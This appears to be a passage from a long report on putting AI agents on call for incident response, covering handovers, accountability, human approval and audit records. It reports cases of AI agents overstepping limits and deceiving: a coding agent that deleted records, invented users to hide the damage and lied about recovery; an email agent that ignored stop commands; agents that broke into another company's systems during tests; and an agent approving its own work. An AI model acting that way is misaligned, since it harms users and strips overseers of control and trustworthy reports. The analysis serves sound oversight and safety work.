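Tane suggests a two-week trial in which a team sends its noisiest alert to an agent that can only read data, and counts how often the engineers reach a conclusion that the agent didn't. This is a sensible way to begin but a poor test. If the alert fires 40 times and all 40 are false alarms, a program that always answered "nothing is wrong" would get a perfect score. The team also needs to include alerts that preceded real outages.

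Anthropic has an arrangement close to Tane's for the internal system that tests and releases its code, though that system does not serve customers. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes an agent that reads every relevant alert and uses written criteria to decide whether to page someone or wait until morning. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. People review and merge its repairs, although a separate agent can widen or withdraw the release of new features by itself. The account comes from the company that sells the model, and it does not report how often the agent failed to page someone when it should have.

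According to tianpan.co's *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (2026), acknowledging a page means that the incident has an owner who will see it through, so the paging software stops paging anyone else. If an agent acknowledges the page and then pursues the wrong cause for half an hour, the second engineer on the list is never paged. Teams had relied on the person who was paged to understand this commitment, but nobody had written that understanding down as a requirement.

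PagerDuty avoids this problem for now. In July, the company announced that customers could put its agent on call (*SRE Agent on Escalation Policies now available for Early Access*, 2026). According to *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy*, the agent works alongside the human responders, replaces no step in the chain and never delays a page. This may change. On PagerDuty's engineering blog, Bird (2026) writes in *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?* that better tools should, among other things, resolve incidents "before paging humans", but insists that the human still owns the incident when the agent fails.

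Paging a human immediately takes away some of the sleep that Tane promises. As a compromise, the agent can start alone while separate software runs a timer and pages a person if the service hasn't recovered within a few minutes. The agent shouldn't be able to stop the timer by acknowledging the alert.

### Hochstein's objections

Hochstein replied to Tane the next day, but he had published part of the answer six months earlier in the Surfing Complexity post about fixation. He wrote that many incidents may need only one agent, but responders have to recover from every incident. Since any single agent can get stuck on one hypothesis, he argued, every company will sooner or later need a team of people, agents or both.

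A vendor's experience supports him. Birol Yildiz runs ilert, a German company that sells on-call software and an agent for investigating incidents. On SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, he describes investigations in which the agent goes in the wrong direction and then finds more evidence for it. ilert is working on getting the agent unstuck, and is considering having it follow several hypotheses at once, as Tane proposes and Google already does. That should help when the agent has overlooked evidence it had access to. In the invented queue incident, however, every parallel investigation would have lacked the database's login records, and they might all have pointed to a deadlock.

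In his reply to Tane, also on Surfing Complexity, Hochstein considers what happens when an on-call agent fails. He treats the agent as an automatic control system and applies Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must be more complex to handle more possible states of a system. An agent's complexity might let it handle a wide range of faults, but it also makes the combined system harder for people to understand when the agent can't cope.

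Tane assumes that an agent facing a problem it can't solve will page someone. Hochstein fears that it will first try a repair and make things worse. Humans would arrive after several failed attempts, perhaps because the agent paged them or someone noticed the outage growing. They would face the original fault, which was already too hard for the agent, along with the effects of everything it had tried. The agent might still be making changes while they worked, forcing them to fight it for control.

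Hochstein is making a forecast, and he cites no outage that has gone this way. He also doesn't count the incidents that an agent would end before anyone woke up. But the sequence requires only an agent that can act alone and does not recognise its own limits, and the agent in the invented queue incident already failed to mention what it couldn't see. Engineers could use Google's Red Button to take control back from the agent and AI Operator's posted history to see what it had tried, but neither would help until someone realised that the agent was part of the problem.

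The responders who arrive may also be out of practice. Bird draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argues that automation takes over routine work and leaves operators the hardest cases, while removing the practice that prepared them for those cases. Airlines respond by requiring pilots to train in simulators. Bird wants something similar for incident responders but admits they have nothing as good as a flight simulator, partly because real incidents rarely repeat.

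Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when those skills cannot scale, and want engineers to design the agents' limits instead. Yet in their scheme, AI Operator escalates to a human any problem it can't diagnose. As long as it does, Google will need engineers who can repair a service by hand during the worst incidents, and Bird's position seems safer.

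### An agent in command

ilert's *Agentic Incident Management Guide* describes a future agent that acts as "incident commander, resolver, and communicator in one". At the highest of ilert's three levels, which don't match Google's numbering, the agent notices a memory leak, rolls back the faulty version and files a report, and people first hear of the problem from that report. This is a vendor's vision. On SE Radio, Yildiz said that there is currently always a human in the loop, and that ilert warns people who watch its fully autonomous demonstrations not to try this at home.

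The guide's example involves very little command because the agent does all the work itself, leaving nobody to direct. A commander is needed when several responders each know part of the system, and Hochstein's earlier post explains why coordinating them is difficult to automate. If a database is overloaded, its owners can see that the pattern of queries has changed, but only the team sending the queries can say why. Someone has to bring the two teams together, track the current harm to customers and who is investigating each hypothesis, and make sure everyone has the same understanding of the incident.

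An agent can summarise the situation for a person who has just joined, but the summary goes out of date within minutes, and the newcomer has to know to ask for another. A good commander notices that two engineers are working from different assumptions, or that one is stuck, and steps in unprompted. Hochstein thinks that to do this, an agent would need a model of what each responder believes. He knew of no vendor attempting it, though a start-up claimed to be doing so in a comment under the post.

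Reed gives an example of an agent intervening badly during an incident. A company had connected an AI assistant to its internal messages. When a responder wrote in the channel that two colleagues were away from their keyboards and would be back by 7:40, the assistant announced that it had searched the company's knowledge and privately shared a suggestion. The suggestion just repeated that the two colleagues were away and would be back soon.

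Another comment under Hochstein's post describes a worse failure of coordination, in which an agent changes a setting, another program reverts it because the change broke something, and the agent changes it again. Google's gateway checks for concurrent actions before it makes a change, so it may catch some of these loops. This check is a useful way to automate one of a commander's duties, and it doesn't require putting an agent in charge.

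An agent in full command would also need authority over people. A human commander can tell a senior engineer to stop a repair, or send the chief executive off the call. If an agent gave such an order and the engineer thought it was wrong, most companies would surely want the engineer to be able to appeal to a person. That person would have the final say, which under the ordinary definition makes them the incident commander, whatever title the agent has.

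Accounts from companies that sell agents or speak about them at conferences can't show how many teams let an agent act without approval. In the accounts described here, people approve most changes to production. The clearest exception is Google's use of AI Operator in minor incidents.

### Handing over the queue incident

Suppose the invented shop makes its agent the first responder and lets it restart workers without approval. As before, the alert fires at 14:04. At 14:06 the agent, suspecting a deadlock, restarts the workers, which destroys the 4,000 unfinished jobs. The queue keeps growing. By 14:12 the agent has planned a second restart, but the shop requires it to page a human after one failed repair.

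The page should suspend the agent's permission to make changes, so that it can't restart the workers again while the engineer is opening a laptop. Yildiz allows two minutes for a responder to acknowledge a page and two more to reach the computer, which would put the engineer in front of this note at 14:16:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effect on customers | No job has finished since 14:00, including card charges and receipts. |
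| Changes made | The agent restarted all workers at 14:06. The stall continued. |
| How to reverse them | Not possible. The restart erased jobs in memory, and the agent did not count them beforehand. |
| Changes in progress | None. The page cancelled a restart planned for 14:13. |
| Hypothesis | Deadlock. The failed restart is evidence against it. |
| Systems the agent cannot see | The database's login records. |
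| Agent's access | Read only since 14:12. |

The engineer checks the access settings as well as the note to confirm that the agent can no longer make changes. She then posts that she is the incident commander. Google's rule that a successor must firmly accept command matters even more here because the outgoing responder is a program that can't hear hesitation in her voice. Until she posts, the paging software should keep trying the next engineer on the list. If she later wants the agent to make a change, she can approve that one change without restoring its general permission.

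The line about the login records is probably the most useful, because it gives her an obvious first task to assign. The database engineer might then find the expired credential well before 14:31, when the shop found it in the original version. If the shop had paged her at the same time as the agent, she would have been at her computer by 14:08, eight minutes earlier but still too late to save the jobs. Only a limit on the restart itself, such as requiring the agent to check for unfinished jobs first, could have saved them.

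### How to find out which arrangement works

Google has the best evidence so far, though it concerns advice from AI. In an A/B test, AI-generated hypotheses about the cause of an incident cut the mean time to mitigate by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a larger gain of roughly 44% from dashboards that AI assembles for each incident, but they don't say whether they A/B tested the dashboards. They give no comparable figure for AI Operator's own repairs.

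A test of agents as first responders would have to measure more than the mean length of an incident, because the mean can fall while serious outages get longer. In an invented set of 100 incidents, 80 are easy and last 10 minutes each, and 20 are hard and last an hour each, so the mean is 20 minutes. An agent might end the easy ones in 2 minutes but lengthen the hard ones to 75, because humans join later and have to deal with its failed repairs. The mean would fall 17%, to 16.6 minutes, although every hard incident would last 25% longer. A company should therefore report results separately by severity, assign the severity before anyone knows how the incident ended, and measure the harm to customers as well as the time.

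The company should also assign each incident to an arrangement at random when the alert fires. If engineers choose which incidents the agent handles, they will give it the easy ones, and it will look better than it is. For each incident, the company would record how many changes the responders made, how many made things worse, who stopped or reversed them, and how long any human who took over needed to find the real cause.

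The kind of incident Hochstein fears would be rare, and few companies could measure its frequency alone. Krafton had 24 incidents by June 2026. If an agent had acted first in all of them and made none worse, the 95% upper limit on the rate at which it makes incidents worse would be about 12%. Getting that limit below one in a thousand would take nearly 3,000 incidents without such a failure. Google may have that many, but most companies would have to pool their records.

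Rehearsals could answer part of the question sooner. A team could create the same fault in several copies of its system and let an agent make two failed repair attempts in half of them. The team would then bring in engineers who hadn't seen the fault and time how long each took to restore the service. If engineers who took over from the agent with a good handover note still needed much longer than those who worked on the untouched copies, the team would have a strong reason to page people at the same time as the agent.

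## What the on-call engineer, the agent's owner and the vendor answer for

Paging an engineer and an agent at the same time gives the engineer the chance to take command, but it doesn't make the engineer answerable for everything the agent does, since someone else probably chose its permissions and tools. People can explain only what they knew about an outcome and repair only what they can change. To be fair, reviewers therefore have to find out what each person knew or could easily have learned, and what that person could have done about it. At least five parties need this scrutiny after an incident involving an agent.

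| Party | What they could know | What they could change | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who approved a step | The proposal and the evidence shown with it | Whether that step went ahead | Why they approved it |
| Engineer on duty while the agent acted alone | What the agent reported, usually afterwards | What happened after the page | How they responded once they knew |
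| Agent owner | The agent's permissions, tools and past errors | Its permissions and tools | Its limits, and whether anyone tested them |
| Manager who required the agent's use | Targets, staffing and deadlines | All three | The pressure to use the agent, and the time people had to check it |
| Vendor of the model or platform | How it built and tested the product | The product's behaviour and default settings | Defects, unsafe defaults and claims about safeguards |

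Applied too literally, the principle would reward ignorance, because an agent owner who never read about the agent's failures would know less than a diligent owner and so seem to answer for less. The owner's job therefore has to include a duty to learn about those failures. The principle also doesn't decide who compensates customers. The shop in the invented example owes its customers a remedy for the 4,000 lost jobs even if none of its staff could have foreseen the loss.

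### Whether approval gives real control

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, argues that an engineer who must approve an agent's actions also needs enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. The paper examines cases in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real companies' systems during security tests. Raftari uses the term "nominal approval" for routinely confirming an agent's recommendation without examining it independently.

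The available figures on how often people approve an agent's actions come from coding agents, which ask permission before running a command. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%, which the security newsletter Resilient Cyber treated as an admission that the human check was not working.

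An approval rate alone can't show how carefully someone reviewed the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject those ten and approve 99%. Someone who rejected 30 at random without reading any would approve 97%, and would probably let all ten dangerous requests through. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests it counted were likely for safe, routine commands.

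The share of dangerous requests that people stop is a more informative measure. The software site Hyrax describes a test by Anthropic in which people had the chance to stop 1,053 dangerous commands and stopped 143, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue". A classifier, a program that automatically judges each command, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. If the people and the classifier erred independently, adding human review to the classifier would reduce the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11% to about 9.5%.

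Anthropic published the comparison when it made the classifier's checks the default in place of most human approvals, so it was arguing for its own product. The test also doesn't show how often people approve requests without reading them, because someone who reads a command and misses the danger produces the same result. Still, on these figures, an engineer who received a dangerous request after 50 others had about a one in twenty chance of stopping it. The agent owner who decided to send her so many requests had more control over the outcome than she did.

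During an outage, an operations agent might make only three proposals in half an hour, so approval fatigue matters less than in a coding session, but the engineer has to decide while a queue grows and customers wait. To measure how well its own engineers review proposals, a team can follow Raftari's suggestion to insert prohibited or ambiguous ones into controlled exercises and record how many the engineers correctly reject, how long they take and how heavy their workload is.

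### When a careful reader approves bad advice

An engineer may read a proposal closely and still approve a bad one. The nursing study that Reed cites, by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University, is good evidence of how this happens. They describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. They did so under four conditions:

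- without AI;
- with an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's vital signs;
- with both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants did well if they rated emergency patients high and the others low. Reed quotes gains of 53 to 67% with the most accurate predictions and declines of 96 to 120% with the most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told the two groups apart without AI, so a decline can exceed 100%. If participants without AI rated emergency patients four points higher than the others on average, a decline of 100% would remove that difference, and a decline of 120% would leave them slightly more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

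The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy without it. When participants saw its misleading predictions, they got those cases wrong too. Follow-up analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell when a prediction was mistaken. The researchers do not attribute the results to lack of effort or to participants consciously deciding to leave the judgment to the AI. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) adds that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar and overwhelmed the annotations, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction.

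Annotations without a prediction had a similar but smaller effect. This partly supports Reed's preference for AI that presents evidence without a recommendation, but a team that follows his advice will lose some of the benefit when the AI is right.

The figures describe the algorithm at its best and worst, so they don't show how much harm it would do in ordinary use, where very misleading predictions might be rare. Nearly all the participants were students rating old cases with no patient at risk. An engineer can also run another query before deciding. But the result makes it harder to infer carelessness from a bad approval. If a reviewer finds that the engineer read the proposal, weighed it and still approved the restart, telling engineers to read more carefully won't prevent another bad approval.

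According to AI Frontiers, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. If the same is true of software, requiring a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes, as Amazon reportedly did, is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A team could instead ask a second engineer to write down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's. This takes a few minutes, so it makes sense mainly for irreversible changes.

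### Approving steps without approving the outcome

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that even attentive people approve actions at the wrong level. They describe a task in ordinary language, but permissions and confirmation requests apply to single operations, such as running one command. The harm comes from the combined outcome of those operations, which nobody approved. Huang writes that a record could contain 47 approvals without showing what they would lead to.

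Huang opens with the case of Lemkin, an investor who spent days building software with Replit's coding agent and wrote his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 executives' records and invented four thousand users to hide the damage. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. Huang puts the Cost Explorer outage in the same class. Amazon's engineers had authorised Kiro to help them, but in Huang's view nobody had authorised it to decide that deleting and recreating a production environment was the right repair.

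Nobody wanted the outcome in either case, but neither is a very good example of harm from a sequence of operations. In each, a single deletion caused most of the damage, and a check on that operation could have prevented it.

In a hypothetical case, a service runs on ten servers and needs seven at its current load. An agent asks to take one out of service for repair, and the engineer agrees because nine are enough. The agent then asks for a second, a third and a fourth before any of them has come back, and the engineer approves each one. The requests are worded identically, but the fourth leaves only six servers, and the service starts to fail. To see the danger, the engineer would have had to remember the earlier approvals and know how many servers the load required.

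A program can do this counting for her and refuse any request that would leave fewer than seven servers, no matter who approved it. Google's gateway makes this kind of capacity check. The agent's owner should answer for a missing limit, because the owner can set one before an outage, while an engineer in the middle of one can't.

Huang describes a more ambitious proposal from Google DeepMind to give agents only tasks whose outcomes can be verified automatically. Each part of an agent's plan would have its own limited permission, derived from the task above it. Huang concludes that anyone who gives an agent an open-ended instruction has granted it a licence rather than defined a task.

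Much of incident response would fail this test because the desired outcome is hard to specify in full. It is easy to verify that a queue alert has cleared, but an agent could clear it by deleting every job in the queue. Engineers also have to specify what the repair must preserve, and they often don't realize that something should have been included until it is lost.

Asking people to approve a whole plan may be a reasonable compromise. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only about 3% of single requests. They probably read the plans more closely. But a developer may reject a plan because she wants the software built differently, so the figure doesn't show that people notice dangerous plans.

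Huang assumes that a person gave the approvals. In Reed's translation example, the engineer had asked Claude to confirm the wording with them, but Claude approved a second agent's work itself. A log of that session could show the approval without showing who gave it, and a hurried reviewer might attribute it to the engineer. An approval should count as a person's only if it came through a channel the agent can't use, such as a message to the engineer's phone. If the agent can approve its own work, whoever designed the approval step should answer for that.

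### Watching an agent that acts alone

Sometimes the on-call engineer only watches the agent and takes over if it fails, without approving its actions. Bainbridge studied similar work in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and reports that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. An agent that triages every alert, as Tane recommends, is part of the alarm system, and if it wrongly closes an alert, the engineer may never learn of the problem.

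Even an attentive engineer can't check each decision as the agent makes it. A company automates a job because the machine can do it faster or take more into account than a person, and then asks a person to confirm that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". People can judge only whether the decisions look broadly acceptable.

Taking over is hard because an engineer whose phone has just woken her doesn't know the current state of the system. Operators who controlled a plant by hand knew its state, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

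Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended this work in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, an interview with Endsley, and Reed's talk both go through the five ironies:

- AI is still not very intelligent and handles unfamiliar situations badly.
- The more intelligent and adaptive it becomes, the less people understand it.
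- The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings.
- The more intelligent it is, the harder it is for people to see its limits and biases, and so to know when to use it.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

The first of the five is outdated. Endsley's claim in the interview that AI only recognises statistical patterns does not fit what happened in July 2026, when, as Raftari recounts, OpenAI's agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's infrastructure to break into its production systems. The other four become more serious as agents improve, because engineers who have seen an agent handle 99 incidents well are likely to be less watchful during the hundredth.

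Some evidence from other kinds of work suggests that people lose skills, or never acquire them, when AI takes over part of a task. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports on research in which doctors became worse at spotting abnormalities without the AI after working with it. Scientific American describes an experiment, not yet peer reviewed, in which people who had written code with AI did particularly poorly on questions about diagnosing errors in it. An on-call engineer also has to find the error after an agent gives up, although neither study tested on-call engineers.

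Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Managers control that investment, so if an engineer repairs a service slowly because she has not done it by hand for a year, the manager who gave her no chance to practise has more to explain than she does. Courtney Nash, who cofounded the incident-research group the VOID, argues in Google's *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems* that companies need more experts as they use more AI. She would replace the "where we got lucky" list in postmortems with a record of what the responders did well. A manager could use that record to see which skills the company depends on and would lose if an agent did all the work.

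Control also includes being able to stop the agent, and a stop button, like an approval step, can exist without giving anyone real control. Huang describes a Meta researcher who gave OpenClaw, an AI agent, access to her email and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her consent. It began deleting messages in bulk and continued after she sent several stop commands from her phone, until she shut down the program. Pan argues on tianpan.co that a kill switch is one in name only if the agent can do the damage before the switch takes effect.

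An engineer who first has to answer a page could not stop a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS, even with an excellent off switch. Raftari recommends that teams compare the shortest time in which an agent could cause harm with the time needed to raise an alert, reach a decision and stop the agent. If the harm could come first, the system has to pause the agent before the action. If the system lacks that pause, the agent's owner answers for the omission, and the engineer answers for what she did once she could act.

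### Naming owners before anything goes wrong

*The AI Incident Postmortem Nobody Writes* (Pan, 2026) describes a review after a recommendation system displayed offensive content. The machine-learning engineers blamed the system's source documents, the data engineers blamed the prompt, the product engineers blamed the monitoring, and the infrastructure team blamed a new model version that nobody remembered installing. After two hours they had three action items, none with an owner. Six weeks later the company released the same failure again. Pan doesn't name the company, so the story is only an illustration, but it shows how several teams can each know something about a failure without any of them being responsible for fixing it.

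If a team names the agent's owner before an incident, the review doesn't have to begin with an argument about who owns it. A named owner also has a reason to examine the agent's permissions before something goes wrong. Naming an owner also matters because an agent can outlast the people who set it up, as the Go service in Reed's account outlasted its author.

Raftari proposes four roles for security tests of AI agents. The company providing the agent would name an accountable programme owner, and the organisation running the test would name an environment owner. A security lead would check the containment and have authority to stop the test, and an incident lead would coordinate notification, evidence preservation and repairs. In a small team, one person could hold several roles. Before a test, the owners would approve a record of what the agent may do, with which tools and credentials, for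 how long, and under what conditions someone must stop it.

These roles were designed for laboratories, but operations teams have similar ones. The programme owner corresponds to the agent's owner, the environment owner to the team that runs the production systems, and the incident lead to the incident commander. The authority to stop an agent is the most useful part to copy. According to Raftari, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents scanning its network on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the evaluation continued. Someone with a duty to respond to that signal and the power to halt the evaluation might have prevented the break-in. The proposal is untested, and Raftari relied on public accounts written largely by the companies involved.

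One objection to naming an owner is that a company can do it in order to have someone to blame. An engineer might be named the owner of an agent that a vendor built, an executive bought and another team connected to production. If the engineer can't refuse a new permission or switch the agent off, ownership only makes them a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they have little control over. People would also learn to avoid the role, so it might go to whoever was least able to refuse it.

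Raftari accepts much of this, writing that a person named on a form does not provide effective oversight without visibility, time to act and a working way to stop the agent. A company can test for these by asking the owner to withdraw one of the agent's permissions during a drill, without a manager's consent, and timing how long it takes. It can also check whether the owner has ever rejected a request to give the agent more access. An owner who fails the drill needs more authority, and until they have it, whoever is withholding it should be the named owner.

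### What vendors and regulators leave with the company

A model's vendor knows how it trained and tested the model, but its customers often know very little about either. Huang cites the MIT AI Agent Index, which examined 30 leading agents and found no disclosed internal safety evaluations for 25 of them and no third-party testing for 23. An agent's owner can't reasonably answer for a weakness that only the vendor knew about. But the owner could see that the vendor had published no tests, and could have run some or kept the agent out of production.

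Default settings are clearly the vendor's responsibility. Microsoft made autonomous operation the default for new response plans, and AWS chose a broad default role that it later had to narrow. A customer that accepts a default shares some of the accountability, but the vendor knows that many customers will never change it.

The vendor may itself depend on other suppliers. Pan warns in another post on tianpan.co that a company's contract may name one vendor when the incident arose with one of that vendor's suppliers. PocketOS could ask Anysphere why Cursor's advertised guardrails had failed, but only Anthropic could change how it trained the underlying model. A company that wants evidence from every supplier has to arrange for it in its contracts before an incident, because afterwards the suppliers have a reason to be guarded.

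A contract may also limit what a vendor pays the shop when its product fails. That doesn't help the shop's customers, who bought from the shop and will expect it to put things right.

Financial firms in the EU are less able to shift responsibility to a supplier. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, including reporting major technology incidents to its regulator. The bank may pay another company to file the reports, but it remains responsible for them. If a vendor's agent caused such an incident, the bank would need the vendor's help to explain it, but the agent's role would not excuse a missing report.

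Rules on human oversight leave much of the design to the company that uses the agent. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which would probably not include an online shop's operations agent. Huang objects that the article does not specify whether people must oversee individual operations or the outcome. Singapore's framework for AI agents is more detailed. It calls for limited permissions, human accountability and continuous monitoring, but Huang thinks it still relies on identifying the risky actions beforehand. The nursing study criticizes rules like Article 14 for requiring human oversight without examining how AI affects the judgment of the person providing it. A company could therefore have a person approve every change and still have little real control.

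### The queue incident with the agent in each role

In the invented queue incident, the agent mistook an expired credential for a deadlock, and the resulting restart destroyed 4,000 jobs. At Google's level L1, the agent would only have offered the diagnosis. At L2, as in the original version, it would have proposed the restart for an engineer to approve. At L3, it would have restarted the workers on its own.

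| Party | Agent only diagnosed | Agent proposed, engineer approved | Agent restarted the workers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Why she chose a restart, and what she checked first | What she saw when she approved | What she did after the page reached her |
| Agent owner | Why the agent lacked the login records and gave no warning of this | The same, and what the approval screen left out | The same, and why the agent could restart workers without checking for unfinished jobs |
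| Manager | Whether engineers had the time and practice to diagnose a stall themselves | Whether the approver had time to examine the proposal | Who decided to let the agent act alone, and on what evidence |
| Vendor | Any known tendency to give confident diagnoses from incomplete data | The same, and whether the approval step worked as described | The same, and whether the limits on the agent worked as described |
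| Owner of the worker programs | Why a restart destroys unfinished jobs | The same | The same |

The engineer's responsibility changes most. If the agent only diagnosed the problem, she chose the restart from the actions open to her, and she should be able to say why. She could have looked for unfinished jobs first, or asked the database engineer for the login records. But she had read a confident diagnosis, and the nursing study suggests that this can sway someone who would have judged the case correctly alone. Reviewers should ask what she suspected before she read the diagnosis.

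When the on-call engineer reviews the agent's proposal, she can only agree, refuse or ask for more information while the queue grows. If the screen showed "This restart will destroy 4,000 unfinished jobs" and she approved it, she should explain why. If it showed only "Restart workers to clear deadlock", the agent's owner should explain why the message didn't mention the unfinished jobs, since that would have changed her mind.

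If the agent restarted the workers at 14:06 without asking, the engineer had no part in the loss. She is accountable for her own decisions from 14:16, when she took command. The agent's owner has to explain why the agent was allowed to restart workers without asking, unless a manager overruled the owner's objections. If the manager put the agent into service without access to the login records, the manager also has to give the engineers time to connect it to them.

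The vendor's responsibility is hard to establish from one incident. If replays show that the agent often gives firm diagnoses without mentioning what it can't access, the company can send the results to the vendor and ask for a correction.

The owner of the worker programs has the same duty in every version, because any restart would have destroyed the jobs, even one an engineer ordered without an agent. Someone also needs to be responsible for renewing the credential, whatever the agent did.

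The shop must still deal with the lost jobs. Some customers may be waiting for receipts, but running all 4,000 jobs again could charge people twice, because a worker may have charged a card just before the restart without recording it. Before declaring the incident over, the incident commander should assign a named person to compare the shop's orders with the card company's records.

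## What must be recorded while an agent acts

In the invented queue incident, what the approval screen showed at 14:06 determines whether the engineer or the agent's owner has to explain the 4,000 lost jobs. The engineer may not remember the wording, and the owner may have changed the screen since. Reviewers can determine what she saw only if software saved the text at the time.

They will have five questions about anything the agent did, and without the right records they may reach unfair conclusions.

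| Reviewer's question | What the team has to record | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acted? | The agent's own identity and version | Reviewers think the engineer made the change herself |
| On whose authority? | The person or policy that set the task, and any approval | Reviewers think she approved more than she did |
| On what information? | Instructions, retrieved documents and tool results | Reviewers think the agent ignored evidence that it never received |
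| With what effect? | The state of the system before and after | Reviewers credit the agent with a recovery that someone else brought about |
| Who could have stopped it? | When each person found out, what controls they had, and any stop command | Reviewers fault someone who found out too late |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reach a similar list by starting from the possible causes of an incident. They adapt a method from aviation, in which investigators trace an accident from the pilot's action back to supervision and company practice. For AI agents, they propose three groups of causes:

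- System factors stay the same every time the agent runs. They include its training, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes text between the model and its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular task, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a misleading document.
- Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. They are closest to the harm, and system and contextual factors lead to them.

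Investigators treat each possible cause as a hypothesis and test it against activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks up shoppers' past orders before advising them. The order system sometimes refuses a lookup because the agent has made too many requests, and the agent then gives generic advice. An investigator can find the refused request in the activity log, but would suspect the model after reading only the advice.

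In the queue incident, the login records the agent could not query were a contextual factor. Its confident diagnosis of a deadlock was a cognitive error, and the lack of a system prompt instruction to report what it couldn't see would be a system factor. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap. The cognitive group needs particular caution because a log can show that an agent received a warning and went ahead, but not whether it overlooked or misjudged the warning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a 2026 review that covers this work, calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent", so teams should expect to adapt the scheme.

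### When the log names the engineer

An ordinary audit log records the time, identity, action and target of each request to change something. That is enough when each identity belongs to one person. But if the shop's agent works with the on-call engineer's credentials, the entry for the restart would contain her user name and look the same whether she typed the command, approved the agent's proposal or was asleep while the agent acted alone. A reviewer would probably begin by asking why she restarted the workers. An engineer who did type a bad command could also say the agent did it, and nobody could show otherwise.

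Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out requirements for AI agents at Google. An agent must not use its developers' standing credentials. It needs an identity that software can distinguish from any person's, and a record that nobody can alter must link every action to that identity. Separate identities also let a company reserve some actions, such as approvals, for people. The paper gives no figures on how many of Google's agents meet these requirements.

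Reviewers also need to know whose request the agent was acting on. AWS documents one way to record this for an agent that can query Cost Explorer. When the agent calls another AWS service, the CloudTrail audit log lists the agent's role as the caller and includes the identifier of the user who made the original request. A reviewer can search for all the calls that resulted from one person's requests. CloudTrail leaves out the agent's reasoning, tool calls and conversation, which AWS stores in a separate journal, so the reviewer has to match entries between the two records.

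In TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, an executive at Diagrid, which sells infrastructure for multi-agent systems, warns that accountability becomes less clear each time one agent acts for another. The article recommends a tamper-proof record that ties every event to the component behind it. Cryptography can show that nobody has changed an entry since a known program wrote it, but not that the program recorded everything.

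Several copies of an agent may run at once, so the record should include a unique number for each run as well as the agent's identity. When an alert starts the agent, no person has requested the run, so the record should name the alert policy and the person who approved that policy.

### What each field should contain

The record should include the model version the vendor reported, the model's settings, and the full text of the system prompt and tool descriptions. Teams often change a prompt within hours of an incident as an emergency repair. Reviewers who replay the incident the following week will then be testing different instructions unless someone saved the old ones.

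For the same reason, software should save retrieved documents as the agent received them, because a link may later lead to a corrected page. If Amazon had kept only a link to the outdated wiki page behind one of its March incidents, a reviewer might now find accurate advice there. The record should also show what did not reach the agent. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding doesn't show it all the error messages. If a tool returns 10,000 lines and the scaffolding passes on only the first 200, reviewers need to know where the scaffolding cut the output.

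The record of each tool call must include its exact arguments, its result, its start and end times, and the identity that made it. Without the arguments, "restarted workers" could mean one worker or all of them. The record should also include failed and refused calls, since they may explain why the agent chose a different approach.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) reports, citing earlier research, that people who investigate an agent's failure must reconstruct its "cognitive context" as well as the state of the system. Much of that context is the text the agent received, which should be recorded along with the agent's reasoning text. The reasoning should be labelled as what the agent wrote, because it may not truthfully explain what the agent did.

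An approval entry should identify the approver and the channel, give the time between the request and the answer, and reproduce exactly what the screen showed, including anything the approver had to scroll to see. The record should also include rejected proposals, partly because they show which dangers the engineers noticed.

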